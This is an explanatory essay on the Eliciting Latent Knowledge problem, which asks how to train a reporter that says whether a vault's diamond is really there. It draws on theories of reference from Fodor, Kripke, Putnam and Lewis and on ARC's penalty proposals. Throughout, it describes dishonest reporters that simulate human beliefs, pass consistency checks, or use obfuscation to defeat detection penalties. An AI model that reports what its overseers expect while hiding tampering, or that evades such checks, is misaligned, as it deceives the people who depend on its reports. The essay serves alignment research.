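If the developers choose the inputs at random, a dishonest reporter can't predict which other cases its answer has to fit. Computer scientists have studied a similar situation, in which a weak examiner questions two powerful witnesses who can't communicate. A single witness can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two witnesses need a story that holds up under questioning even though neither hears the other's answers. Finding such a story may take longer than exponential time, so honesty might be the easiest way to pass.

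The counterexample is a reporter that plays what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". It predicts which checks a human could apply across many cases and prepares answers that will pass them, rather than predicting what a human would say about one case. With the ten evenings, it could base one story on features that all ten share and repeat it each time. The reporter would still be using the human's probabilities, but once per plan instead of once per evening.

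This may or may not take less computation than honesty. The checks depend mostly on the human's model, so the computation needed to pass them may not grow much as the predictor grows, while the computation needed to translate may. Suppose the predictor's model is 10¹² times as large as the human's, and the reporter can find the human's errors with a model twice the human's size. If the computation per run is proportional to size, a million runs of the smaller model take two millionths of the computation of a single run of the predictor. The dishonest reporter might even look more consistent than the translator, because the human's expectations contain systematic errors and the translator doesn't adjust its answers to suit them. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this is fatal to the approach.

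### Who counts as an observer?

How much the independence clause rules out depends on who "every observer" includes. If it means only the people at the screen, the clause rules out only a reporter that always agrees with them. If it also includes the operator, the experts and the humans with AI assistants, the clause also rules out reporters that simulate any of them. It still allows a reporter that simulates an even better judge, and it still allows the reporter that samples.

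If the developers extended the clause to every possible observer, it would also exclude the direct translator. One possible observer can read the predictor's internal state perfectly and believes what it represents, so that observer's conclusions are the same as the direct translator's answers. Between these extremes, the developers would have to name the best observer who can still be fooled, and they can't identify that observer from ordinary beliefs about diamonds.

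People who say that appearances can deceive probably mean that the diamond is there or gone whatever anyone concludes, and that in ordinary cases people conclude that it is there *because* it is. They probably don't mean to rank observers.

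## Does it help to require that the diamond cause the appearances?

In ordinary cases, the diamond reflects light, the camera turns that light into a picture, and observers who see the picture conclude that the diamond is there. The causal clause covers the first part of this chain by requiring that the camera show the diamond because it is there. This is the most promising addition to the description because the diamond's presence comes before the video and the observers' conclusion comes after it, a difference that remains even when the observers are right that the diamond is there.

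If someone removes the diamond while the camera is working, both the video and the observer's conclusion change, but talking the observer out of the conclusion leaves the video unchanged. So h, the quantity that tracks what a human would conclude, doesn't cause the appearances and fails the causal clause in ordinary cases as well as in cases of tampering, even though it matches the presence of the diamond perfectly in training.

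To use the clause this way, the developers have to distinguish causes from correlations among the predictor's variables, but "because" isn't one of the terms they share with the predictor. Even if they could make this distinction, another candidate would pass.

### A diamond, or something that will look like one

Let k be "yes" if the vault contains a diamond or anything else that will produce a convincing video of one, such as a glass copy, a screen in front of the lens or a corrupted memory chip.

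In the earlier set of 1,000 cases, k is "yes" in the 600 with a diamond and in the 100 with a perfect fake video. The human simulator answers "there" in the same 700 cases, so k matches its perfect scores on the entry, expectation and report clauses. But k describes the vault before the camera records it, and in all 700 cases something in the vault makes the camera show a diamond, so k satisfies the causal clause too.

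It can even satisfy the independence clause. Suppose a thief leaves a photograph on the pedestal that would normally fool nobody, but a random camera fault blurs the part that reveals it as a fake. Then k is "no", because this arrangement would not normally convince anyone, yet every observer concludes that the diamond is there.

"A diamond or a fake" can pass a common test of causation even when the diamond fails it. The test counts one thing as a cause of another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. Suppose a thief has prepared a film that will start as soon as the pedestal is empty. For now the diamond is there and the camera shows it. Without the diamond, the film would have produced the same video, so the diamond fails the test and "a diamond or a fake" passes it. The test therefore doesn't support the objection that the only real cause is the diamond or the fake,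 whichever produces the video in a given case.

Philosophers know that this test goes wrong when a cause has a backup. A better test would follow the actual process by which light travels from the stone to the lens. It would correctly count the diamond as the cause in the 600 cases and the fake as the cause in the other 100, but it wouldn't settle whether the word "diamond" covers both stones.

### Dogs and foxes

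Philosophers have a similar problem in explaining what thoughts are about. Causal theories of mental content start from the idea that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates their appeal with Dennis Stampe's example of a photograph of one of two identical twins. The picture looks equally like Judy and Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

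A fox in poor light may also cause the thought of a dog. We want to say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog, but if a thought is about whatever causes it, this one is about dogs or foxes, and it is correct. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, which Jerry Fodor made well known in 1984. In the vault, the fake corresponds to the fox, and k to "dog or fox".

Fred Dretske's solution relies on a training period. A teacher makes sure that a learner comes to respond to real dogs and not to foxes or stuffed toys. This gives the response the function of indicating dogs, so if a fox triggers it later, the resulting thought is false.

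The developers of a reporter also have a training period, during which people understand every case. Fodor objected to Dretske that there is no clear point at which a child stops learning a word. That objection doesn't apply to developers, who know when they stop training a reporter, but his other objection does. Suppose a student finishes training, immediately sees a fox and thinks "dog". The fox would have caused the same thought just before training ended, so perhaps the student learned "dog or fox" all along. Likewise, if one of the training cases had contained a perfect fake, the people supplying the answers would have said that the diamond was there.

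We could reply that the teacher *meant* dogs. Causal theorists can't use this reply, because they want to explain what thoughts are about without relying on what other thoughts are about. The developers don't have this restriction. They do mean the stone, but nothing in the training answers conveys this to the reporter.

Another type of theory relies on evolution. Suppose certain neurons save rabbits' lives by making them freeze when a dog appears. The neurons respond both to dogs and to things that merely look like dogs, but of these, only dogs eat rabbits, so perhaps the neurons have the function of indicating dogs. Critics reply that by this reasoning the neurons indicate a certain type of predator, not dogs in particular. Similarly, the vault owner's purposes favour the diamond over a film of it, because nobody will buy the film as a diamond, but they don't clearly favour the diamond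 over a copy that would fool every buyer.

### Nearer causes

Rival causes also arise without fakes. When someone sees a dog, light from the dog forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off signals in the brain that lead to a thought about the dog. The image causes the thought as much as the dog does, so a causal theory also has to solve the *distality problem* of explaining why the thought is about the distant dog rather than the image.

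The camera has a chain of its own. The stone affects the light that reaches the lens, and the light affects the picture in the camera's memory. Each of these comes before the finished video, and each is a possible referent that satisfies the causal clause. They give different answers when a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing video behind:

| Possible referent | Glass copy on the pedestal | Screen in front of the lens | Corrupted memory |
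|---|---|---|---|
| The stone on the pedestal | gone | gone | gone |
| An object that looks like a diamond | there | gone | gone |
| Light at the lens as if from a diamond | there | there | gone |
| A picture of a diamond in the memory | there | there | there |

The stone is the only candidate that gives the right answer in all three thefts, and it is also the earliest cause in the table. But the developers can't just choose the earliest cause, because other causes come before the stone. The camera shows a diamond today partly because the owner put one in the vault last year, and "the owner put a diamond here" remains true after a theft. The 300 cases of open theft rule out that candidate, but not "the owner put a diamond here and nobody has openly taken it", which is wrong about every hidden theft.

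### Which causes depend on which

Fodor offered a way to rank causes that doesn't mention normal conditions or a training period. Foxes cause thoughts of dogs only because dogs do, but dogs don't cause them only because foxes do. On his *asymmetric dependence* theory, a mental symbol means "dog" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the symbol.
2. If anything else causes the symbol, it does so only because dogs do, and the reverse isn't true.
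3. This dependence holds at the present moment and isn't just a matter of history.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had made them salivate first, but their salivation didn't mean "food".

The theory seems to give the right result for "diamond". A glass copy makes people think of diamonds only because diamonds do, and diamonds would still do so if nobody could make a convincing copy. The theory also covers prompts that involve no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who thinks of a dog on hearing the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" This person has no false belief, but the thought isn't about the question. Similarly, the question "What is in the vault?" can make someone think of a diamond without becoming part of what "diamond"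 means.

However, diamonds prompt the word only through their appearance. Suppose for simplicity that they have a single distinctive look. If diamonds changed their look, they would no longer prompt the word, but anything with the old look still would. If instead diamonds kept their look but it stopped prompting the word, diamonds would stop prompting it too. Whether diamonds prompt the word therefore depends on whether the look does, but not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the word means the look.

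Fodor himself discussed this problem. It takes a different form if diamonds have many appearances, such as their sparkle from different angles and the way they feel. No single appearance is then fundamental, because if one stopped prompting the word, the others would still prompt it. But diamonds aren't fundamental either, because each appearance could prompt the word without a diamond. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the theory may then give the word no meaning.

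Some causes bypass appearances. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a microelectrode could trigger the relevant neurons whether or not dogs do. The attack on the camera's memory is the equivalent in the vault. A thief chooses to insert a picture of a diamond because of what diamonds look like, but the attack would physically work even if no diamond had ever appeared on camera.

Fodor's test works better on the reporters than on people. The human simulator's answer, "there", depends on the forecast video, so if we cut the link between the diamond and the video, the answer follows the video. The direct translator reads the predictor's representation of the diamond, so its answer would still follow the diamond. This would distinguish the two reporters, but the developers could make the cut only after they had found that representation in the predictor.

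### Rewarding reporters that stop early

Christiano and colleagues tried to use the order of events in training without first finding the diamond. If we list the predictor's variables in the order it computes them, the forecast video comes last. It is suspicious if a reporter needs that variable to say where the diamond is, because the predictor should have computed the diamond's location as a step toward forecasting the video.

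They therefore considered penalising a reporter both for the computation needed to produce the variables it reads and for its own computation. Without the second penalty, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat the predictor's computation itself.

Suppose the predictor works through an hour of video, using one unit of computation per minute. A thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond in minute 5, and the screen rips in minute 50. The direct translator can answer "gone" after 5 units. The human simulator can't determine what a human will conclude until the predictor reaches the rip, so it needs about 50. If the screen never rips, the human simulator has to continue to the end of the video.

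Christiano and colleagues then found a reporter that defeats the penalty. Their counterexample works as follows:

1. The predictor is so large that every further variable is expensive. The reporter therefore reads the variables gradually and stops when further reading is no longer worth the cost.
2. To stop sooner, it looks for arguments that already settle the answer. For example, it might run a faster but less accurate simulation that is sometimes confident enough.
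3. Ideally, it would answer "there" only after finding an argument that the diamond will really be in the room. But it can often stop sooner if it also answers "there" once it can show that at least one of two things is true: the diamond will be safe, or people will think it is. People are right in every training case, so this shortcut never leads to a wrong answer in training.
4. After training, a very competent thief begins by tampering with the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens. He will take the diamond only if he can do so undetected, and it isn't yet clear whether he will.
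5. It is already clear that the human won't believe anyone has stolen the diamond. The reporter stops, answers "there", and never reads the part of the computation that contains the theft.

In step 3, the reporter has effectively adopted k. The penalty was supposed to exclude an answer that depends on the end of the video, but a reporter can sometimes work out what people will believe before it can work out what is true. The thief creates such a case by tampering first. The vault's own plan could also create one, because a search for plans that get the answer "there" will favour this type of tampering.

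The penalty may still help, because this reporter must be able to translate directly to find arguments that the diamond is really there, even though it sometimes takes a shortcut instead. If developers knew all the shortcuts, they could let a reporter use them in training and remove them afterwards, leaving the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that improved penalties would typically produce reporters that use direct translation in this way. Developers also won't generally know the shortcuts in advance.

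Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed related penalties. Some would penalise a reporter more the more variables it reads. Others would train a second model to reconstruct the video from the variables the reporter reads, and penalise the reporter if the second model succeeds. If the reporter can choose what to read as it goes along, nearly the same counterexample applies, because a few variables may be enough to determine what people will believe but not what is true.

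Fixing the variables in advance would remove that choice, but it could leave an honest reporter unable to answer. A predictor might store its beliefs as a list of sentences whose order depends on what it detected first, so information about the diamond may have no fixed location. Other entrants suggested giving each reporter a random selection of variables, hoping that some selections would allow translation but not simulation. But if simulation needs far fewer variables than translation, almost every selection that allows translation will also allow simulation.

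Another weakness of the penalty is that the order of computation need not match the order of events. A program that simulates a hurricane step by step computes causes before effects, but an AI system that infers an earlier theft from a ripped screen computes the effect first. Abram Demski makes this point in *ELK Thought Dump*, where he distinguishes causation inside the predictor from the predictor's model of causation in the world.

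### Changing one answer and checking the rest

Demski proposes a test based on the second of these. The reporter answers questions and can also modify the predictor so that it reasons as if a particular answer were different. The developers then ask the reporter further questions without telling it about the change. They judge whether its answers, both before and after the change, fit the human model of causes and effects.

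The Alignment Research Center describes a version that changes the predictor's state as little as possible to get the requested answer, then recomputes every later step of the predictor's computation. Researchers use a similar idea when they change a neural network's activations to find out what those activations represent.

Suppose the diamond is on its pedestal and nobody has entered the vault. The developers request a change that removes the diamond but leaves everything before its disappearance the same. If the reporter is a direct translator, the change removes the diamond from the predictor's representation of the room. The new forecast shows an empty pedestal, but the reporter still answers "no" to "Did a thief come in?" because the change didn't add a thief.

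A simple human simulator can change its answer about the diamond only by changing the video. When the developers ask about the thief, it reasons from the picture of an empty pedestal, as a human would, and answers that a thief probably came in. But changing an effect shouldn't change its causes, so the developers can tell that something is wrong.

A reporter that uses k is harder to catch. In this example, removing the diamond is also the smallest change that makes k "no", so the reporter behaves like the direct translator. To catch it, the developers would have to request a stranger change, in which the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it. The translator can represent this as ordinary tampering, whereas k is "no" in such a case only by coincidence.

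Demski also gives a counterexample to his own proposal. A reporter can write a note about the requested change in some part of the predictor instead of making the change. To answer the next question, it reads the note and works out what a human who knew about the change would say. Its answers are then consistent with the change, although it has learned almost nothing from the predictor.

Demski observes that such a reporter would look suspicious because it would read the same part of the predictor for every question. He asks whether this could be used to fix the problem. Developers could penalise a reporter for always reading the same part, but it might then spread copies of its note across many parts and read a different copy for each question.

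Another limitation of the test is that people may be wrong about causes. If the predictor understands the camera better than they do, a correct reporter will sometimes give answers they don't expect. For a simpler version of the test, Demski suggests averaging the penalty over several possible causal models, weighted by how likely people think each one is. This reduces the penalty for a reporter whose answers fit a model that people consider possible but not the most likely. It doesn't help when nobody has considered the true mechanism.

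### Samples of a kind

Each clause so far sets a condition that the referent must meet in every case the clause applies to. Saul Kripke, in his 1970 lectures, and Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), gave appearances a smaller role. On their view, people use the look of a substance to pick out samples, and the word then names the underlying kind they belong to. People can use the word correctly for centuries without knowing what that kind is.

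Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. He argued that this liquid isn't water. It wasn't water in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the difference, because "water" already named the kind of liquid in Earth's rivers and lakes.

Imitation diamonds are a real example. Diamond is crystalline carbon. Cubic zirconia is a form of zirconium oxide, and moissanite is silicon carbide, but both can look very much like diamond when cut. Jewellers often test a stone by measuring how quickly it draws heat away from a warm tip. Cubic zirconia fails this test because it conducts heat poorly, but moissanite conducts heat so well that it can pass an ordinary thermal test for diamond.

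When jewellers discovered this, they concluded that the tester could be wrong, not that moissanite was diamond, and they added other tests. One is to look through a magnifying glass for doubled edges on the far facets, which moissanite can show because it splits light into two rays. If "diamond" had meant "whatever passes the tester", there would have been no error to correct.

This view changes the scoring of the vault's 1,000 cases. People now use the appearance clauses to find samples, and a fake video isn't a sample just because it satisfies them. People can start with stones they have examined under good conditions and ask in each other case whether the same kind of thing is on the pedestal. In the 100 cases with the fake video, no such thing is there, so the answer "gone" no longer counts against the direct translator. The developers also don't have to decide how much weight to give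 each clause.

However, describing a kind of thing doesn't identify a particular stone. If a thief replaces the owner's diamond with one from a laboratory, the owner's diamond is gone, but there is still a diamond on the pedestal, since laboratory diamonds are also crystalline carbon. To identify a particular stone, the description also needs something like the linking clause, which follows that stone over time.

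### The same kind in what respect?

Every sample belongs to many kinds. The jeweller's stone is a diamond, but it is also a crystal, a gem and a piece of carbon. If "diamond" named everything made of carbon, graphite would be diamond too. The stone also belongs to the kind "things that look like this", and so would a good imitation. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, after the Latin word for "as", because the samples have to fix the word's meaning *as* samples of one kind and not another.

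The training cases have the same ambiguity. Each "yes" case is an example of both a diamond on a pedestal and an arrangement that makes a convincing video of a diamond. The instruction "the same kind of thing as in these cases" fits d, the quantity that tracks the diamond, and k equally well.

One reply is that people intend to name the kind that *explains* why the samples look as they do. Carbon atoms in a certain arrangement explain why a cut diamond sparkles. "Something that will convincingly look like a diamond" doesn't explain the sparkle, because it only describes the effect. This is a good objection to the English phrase, but k can also be a quantity in the predictor that is "yes" if the stone is there, a screen is up, or the memory is corrupt, and each of those facts explains a video of a diamond. The reply would also require developers to apply the word "explains" to the predictor's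 variables.

Negative samples can help. The developers can show the reporter graphite, glass, cubic zirconia and moissanite, all labeled as not diamond. This excludes "piece of carbon" and "anything that looks like diamond to the naked eye". But people can provide a negative sample only if they know that it isn't a diamond, so they can't provide a fake that nobody can detect. The description "a diamond, or a fake that nobody can detect" therefore fits all the samples, positive and negative. Better tests make this description narrower, just as better observers did for the human simulator, but don't eliminate it.

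Excluding all disjunctions would also be wrong, since some ordinary words cover two kinds. People used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, before chemists could tell them apart, and they still call both jade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against Fodor. At the time, anything that stopped jadeite from prompting the word would also have stopped nephrite from prompting it, and vice versa, so neither dependence was more basic. If half the "diamonds" in the world's jewellery had turned out to be moissanite from the beginning, "diamond" might have become a word like "jade". In fact the usual samples are all one kind, whereas screens, glass copies and corrupt memory chips have little in common except what they do to the video. This seems like a reason to prefer the stone, but it depends on counting some groupings as more natural than others.

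### If the predictor has a variable for the kind

The view of Kripke and Putnam is most useful when the predictor already distinguishes the kind from its imitations. ARC describes a predictor with a detailed physical model, in which a diamond is one of many stable patterns of atoms that reflect light. Such a predictor might have a single variable for "a crystal of carbon is on the pedestal". The developers would need only samples and enough facts to guide a search to this variable, without having to define the crystal. The variable would give the right answer even in cases of tampering that no human could recognise.

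Christiano and colleagues sketch a search of this type for a predictor that reasons about quarks. A person might say that a diamond is some unknown configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle. This description, which can be incomplete, specifies a family of functions of the predictor's variables, and the search looks for one that fits everything else people know about diamonds.

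This could be simpler than simulating a human, because a simulator has to contain everything the human believes about diamonds. If a few facts are enough to identify diamonds, the human's other beliefs are predictions that can confirm the result. For example, suppose a search using only rarity, hardness and sparkle finds a configuration that also conducts heat well. This is evidence that the search found diamond and not just something that matches the three facts.

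But the human simulator passes that check too. Because people believe that diamonds conduct heat well, it answers that they do, and it fits everything else people know about diamonds for the same reason. The search can find the direct translator only if the family of functions excludes the simulator from the start. Machine learning might discover a suitable family, but Christiano and colleagues say it isn't clear that one exists. The word "configuration" seems to exclude the simulator, since a human's conclusion isn't an arrangement of quarks on a pedestal. But the developers have to express this restriction in the predictor's variables, and they don't yet know which of those variables describe the pedestal.

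A predictor may also have no separate variable for the kind of stone. If it learned only from video, and diamond and moissanite looked the same in all of it, distinguishing them would not have improved its forecasts. The owner's word "diamond" would still refer to diamond, but the predictor would have no knowledge of the difference for a reporter to translate.

The same predictor has an obvious use for a variable like k, because its task is to forecast what the camera will show. It may represent "this will look like a diamond on camera" early in its computation, regardless of what it later computes about the stone. If it also has a variable for the crystal, both variables come before the video and fit the samples.

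## Can simplicity or naturalness decide between the two?

If some groupings are more natural than others, the stone has an advantage as a referent over a mixture of screens, glass copies and corrupt memory chips. David Lewis built a theory of reference on this kind of advantage. His ranking of groupings by naturalness could explain why the direct translator is right, but it is hard to apply to a predictor. Machine learning has a rough counterpart in penalties that steer training towards simpler or faster reporters. These penalties are easier to apply, but they can favour the wrong reporter.

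### Natural properties

Hilary Putnam argued that if our words refer to whatever makes our total theory true, that theory can hardly be false, because it is easy to find some interpretation that makes a consistent theory true. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, finds this incredible and concludes that what our words refer to must depend on something besides making the theory true.

Lewis had already proposed, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), that the constraint on what a word refers to comes from the candidate referents themselves. The members of some classes are objectively alike, but most classes are miscellaneous. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and green things form a less natural class than either. "Grue" things, which are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue, form a still less natural one. On his view, when two candidates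 fit the use of a word equally well, the word refers to the more natural one.

Naturalness comes in degrees, and Lewis weighs it against how well a meaning fits what people say. Electric charge is more natural than diamond, but "diamond" doesn't mean charge, because charge doesn't fit what people say about diamonds. Carbon is probably more natural than diamond too, and the only reason "diamond" doesn't mean carbon is that this meaning wouldn't fit what people say about graphite.

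Lewis applies the idea to a puzzle of Saul Kripke's. Quaddition matches addition for small numbers, but gives the answer 5 whenever one of the numbers exceeds some bound. The puzzle is what makes it true that a student who has only worked with small numbers means addition rather than quaddition. Lewis answers that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", so she means addition by default and would have to do something special to mean quaddition. By the same reasoning, "the diamond is there" is the default over "the diamond is there, or training is over", although the two agree on every training case. Naturalness therefore offers an answer to the argument from coincidence.

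Lewis also shows what can happen without it. To interpret a person, we assign them a probability and a value for each possible world, and the assignment fits if it makes sense of their behaviour given their evidence. Suppose the vault's owner has the same evidence and behaves the same way in two worlds. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, a thief has it and the video is a perfect fake. The owner gives the first world a probability of 0.97 and a value of 100, and the second a probability of 0.001 and a value of 0. A perverse interpreter could swap the two pairs of numbers. On that interpretation, the owner is almost certain that a thief has his diamond, and he values that outcome highly. The total probability of the two worlds is still 0.971 and they still contribute 97 to his expected value, so the perverse interpretation fits his behaviour equally well.

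Lewis excludes such interpretations with principles of charity, by which he credits people with beliefs and desires that are reasonable for someone who has lived their life. He presumes that people think about fairly natural properties, but he attributes mistakes to those who have lived under deceptive conditions. An owner who watches a fake video can therefore have a false belief about the stone instead of a true belief about the picture.

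Interpreters disagree about what Lewis intended here, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* offers four arguments against the orthodox reading. Lewis says it would be better to start with the content of thoughts and then go on to language.

### Why the diamond ranks higher

Lewis holds that a property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting it to the fundamental properties of physics. Diamond can be defined in terms of carbon atoms and their arrangement, whereas a definition of "what a human would conclude" has to include the camera, the screen and a human brain. What a human would conclude also depends on things outside the vault, since a blow to the observer's head could change it without changing the pedestal or anything on it.

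Lewis's example of a hot skillet counts against the candidate k, "a diamond or anything else that will produce a convincing video of one". The motion of the skillet's molecules melts some butter. Lewis denies that there is a second event, the skillet's containing whatever plays the role of heat, that also melts it. Many different phenomena could have played that role, and which one does depends on what happens elsewhere in the world, so he calls the property of containing whatever plays it "highly disjunctive and extrinsic". A property that unnatural can't cause anything. If he is right, k fails the causal clause after all, because the real causes of the video are the stone, the screen and the corrupt chip.

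Naturalness still doesn't guarantee the right result. On the 1,000 cases with 100 fake videos, the human simulator fits the appearance clauses better than the translator, so naturalness has to outweigh the difference in fit, not just break a tie. Lewis admits that the trade-off between fit and naturalness is vague. For "funny", fit also has to outweigh naturalness, because the right referent is an unnatural property that depends on audiences.

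### Simple in whose vocabulary?

How simple something is depends on the words available for describing it. Lewis shows this by taking any theory, however complicated, and inventing a predicate F that is true of all and only the things in worlds where the theory holds. The theory can then be stated as one short axiom, "everything is F". He proposes comparing the simplicity of theories only when their basic vocabulary refers to perfectly natural properties.

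There is no particular reason for a predictor to use that vocabulary. It may have a single variable for k, because k helps it forecast video, but need 10,000 variables to represent a crystal of carbon. k would then be far simpler than the diamond when measured in the predictor's variables. To restore Lewis's ranking, the developers would have to know which combinations of variables represent carbon or electric charge, which is again the problem of ontology mismatch.

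Developers also can't solve the problem by adding the sentence "'diamond' names something natural" to their description. Putnam dismisses every proposed constraint as just more theory, because its words, including "natural", need referents too. Lewis replies that referents must actually be natural, and that it isn't enough for a sentence about naturalness to come true. I think this defends the claim about reference well, but it gives developers nothing to compute.

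Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, considers several alternative rankings, including a "parochial" one. A ranking that depended on human interests might well favour diamonds. But a predictor needn't share human interests, just as it needn't share the vocabulary of physics.

### Penalising complexity

Developers can instead measure the reporters. Christiano and colleagues add a penalty to the error that training reduces:

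- Total = error on the training answers + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If people answer every training question correctly, the two reporters score equally on the first term, and training should select the one with the lower penalty.

A strong enough preference for the translator can outweigh a few human mistakes in the training answers. Suppose the translator's penalty is 20 points lower than the simulator's and λ is 0.1, which gives the translator an advantage of 2. If each mistaken answer reduces this advantage by 1, two mistakes cancel it and a third makes the simulator the better choice. Raising λ would increase the advantage, but raising it too far would favor a reporter that always answers "there", which is simpler than either.

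The obvious way to discourage the human simulator is to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, including how they connect thieves, doors and diamonds, whereas a translator only has to specify where each human concept is in the predictor. Training methods that favour simple models, such as stopping early or keeping the network's weights small, might therefore favour the translator.

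The trouble is that the human model has a fixed size and the predictor doesn't. Suppose the simulator needs 100,000 units of description, however large the predictor is. Suppose a translator for all questions needs one unit for every 100 variables in the predictor, and a translator that only says whether the diamond is on its pedestal needs one unit for every 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern:

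| Variables in the predictor | Human simulator | Translator, all questions | Translator, one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million | 1 million |

The preference for the full translator ends when the predictor reaches 10 million variables. Christiano and colleagues considered training a separate reporter for a single question. In this example, that raises the limit to 1 billion variables, but a larger predictor would still exceed it.

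Translation could become more complex because each new layer of abstraction takes the predictor further from human concepts. Counting the people in a room is fairly easy if the predictor reasons about rigid bodies, but the function that finds a person gets longer as the predictor moves to molecules, atoms and then fields. In the Game of Life version, a person recognises one type of object by its 13 live cells and its speed, but the translator has to store the pattern itself. As patterns grow, the translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the human's rules for objects grow more slowly.

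Christiano and colleagues concede that this can't continue forever, since the physical world has only finite complexity. But they think translation may already be quite complex for existing neural networks.

Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed simplifying the reporter's input. A second model would compress the predictor's state as far as possible while keeping enough information to answer a large set of questions. But the shortest code for those answers may come from a human simulator, which can list the worlds that a human would consider possible, give short codes to the likely ones, and discard everything in the predictor that means nothing to people. The Alignment Research Center still awarded the idea a prize, because finding that code may take too much computation.

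### A human model for free

The table counts the whole human model toward the simulator's complexity, which may be a large overestimate. A predictor that forecasts videos of people already needs a good model of how people behave. If the reporter can use that model, it only has to specify where to find it and how to give it the video. Suppose this takes 500 units instead of 100,000. The simulator is then simpler than the full translator once the predictor has more than 50,000 variables, and simpler than the one-question translator above 5 million. At 10 million variables, the one-question translator takes 1,000 units, which is less than the simulator's original 100,000 but more than its new 500.

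Christiano and colleagues think the reporter will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people if the two are trained together. They mostly set this problem aside because preventing reuse wouldn't be enough. A reporter that can't use that model can build its own, which may still be simpler than translating what the predictor knows.

Other contest entrants suggested looking for the human model inside the reporter. Developers could penalise a reporter if a small change would turn it into a good predictor of human behaviour. The counterexample is an obfuscated simulator, a program that gives the same answers as the ordinary one but is too scrambled for anyone to adapt to another task. Scrambling adds some complexity, but if simulation starts out much simpler than translation, the scrambled version may still be simpler.

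### Penalising computation time

Comparing the two by running time can give a different result from comparing them by program length, because a short program can take a long time to run. The predictor has already computed what is happening in the vault, so the translator can look up the result, while the human simulator has to do its own inference from the video. If harder cases require more inference, the translator could remain faster however large the predictor becomes.

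Looking things up also takes computation, though. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the translator must read one in every thousand, which takes 10¹⁰ steps. If human inference on the training cases takes a million steps, the simulator is 10,000 times faster. If a case instead requires searching 2⁴⁰ possibilities (about 10¹²), the translator is about a hundred times faster.

So the penalty fails if inference on the training cases is easy. Adding hard cases isn't enough to fix this, because the predictor may not have solved them. If it hasn't decoded an encrypted message, for example, the translator has nothing to look up. The useful cases are ones that the predictor has solved, that a simulator can solve only slowly, and whose answers the developers know.

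Christiano and colleagues were much more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample than the earlier ones. A larger predictor defeats the complexity penalty, but here they couldn't rule out that a cleverly chosen set of training cases would give the translator a lasting advantage. As with the penalty on late variables, they would also settle for a reporter that can translate but sometimes uses a shortcut, because they think getting that far might solve the hardest part of the problem.

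### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might decide whether the diamond is there by checking whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would give meaningless answers for a predictor that used those variables for something else. The simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works well with.

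There is a reason for this, although it looks like a hack. Someone who knows the human model and how it maps onto the predictor already knows a lot about the predictor, so the translator's description can also shorten the predictor's. Suppose the predictor takes 1,000 units to describe by itself, the translator 300 and the simulator 200. If the translator's description shortens the predictor's by 300 units, the two together take 1,000. The simulator's description doesn't shorten the predictor's at all, so those two together take 1,200.

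A dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by first checking which predictor it has. It memorises what the predictor should look like, makes one or two spot checks before each answer, and gives nonsense answers if anything is different. Otherwise it simulates a human. This reporter works with only one predictor and needs hardly any extra computation.

It does need to store a description of the predictor, which helps the translator if that description is long. But a huge predictor can have a short description. For example, a physics simulation may contain enormous numbers of atoms that all obey the same few laws. If the predictor takes only 50 units to describe, the translator can save at most 50, so the translator and predictor together take at least 300, while the simulator and predictor take 250.

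Real predictors may not be so compact, because they must also represent the people in the room, and human psychology is complicated to describe. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, though they don't consider the question settled. The simulator describes how a human answers questions just as fully as the translator does, so it helps compress that part of the predictor just as much. Two contest entries proposed also penalising reporters that developers could easily adapt to work with many predictors, but a scrambled version of the dishonest reporter defeats that proposal too.

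### Fixing meaning and improving the odds

Lewis claims that being natural is part of what makes a property the content of a thought, not just that people happen to find natural properties interesting. If he is right, the owner's word referred to the stone before anyone trained a reporter, and it would still refer to the stone if training produced a simulator.

The penalties can't determine which reporter is correct. In the table, the full translator has the lower penalty when the predictor has 9 million variables, and the simulator has the lower penalty when it has 11 million. But adding 2 million variables to a predictor doesn't change what its owner is asking. A penalty is only useful if it is lower for the correct reporter. To judge whether it has worked, developers need another basis for deciding which reporter is correct.

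Penalties can still be useful if they only improve the odds of getting an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails later is probably simulating humans, so an alarm that no human would have raised should be taken seriously. This protects the vault only if at least one reporter detects each problem, and the argument fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing.

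### What training favours in practice

These arguments assume that training selects the simplest reporter. The biases of real training are harder to describe, and recent experiments give little reason to think that they favor a truthful reporter.

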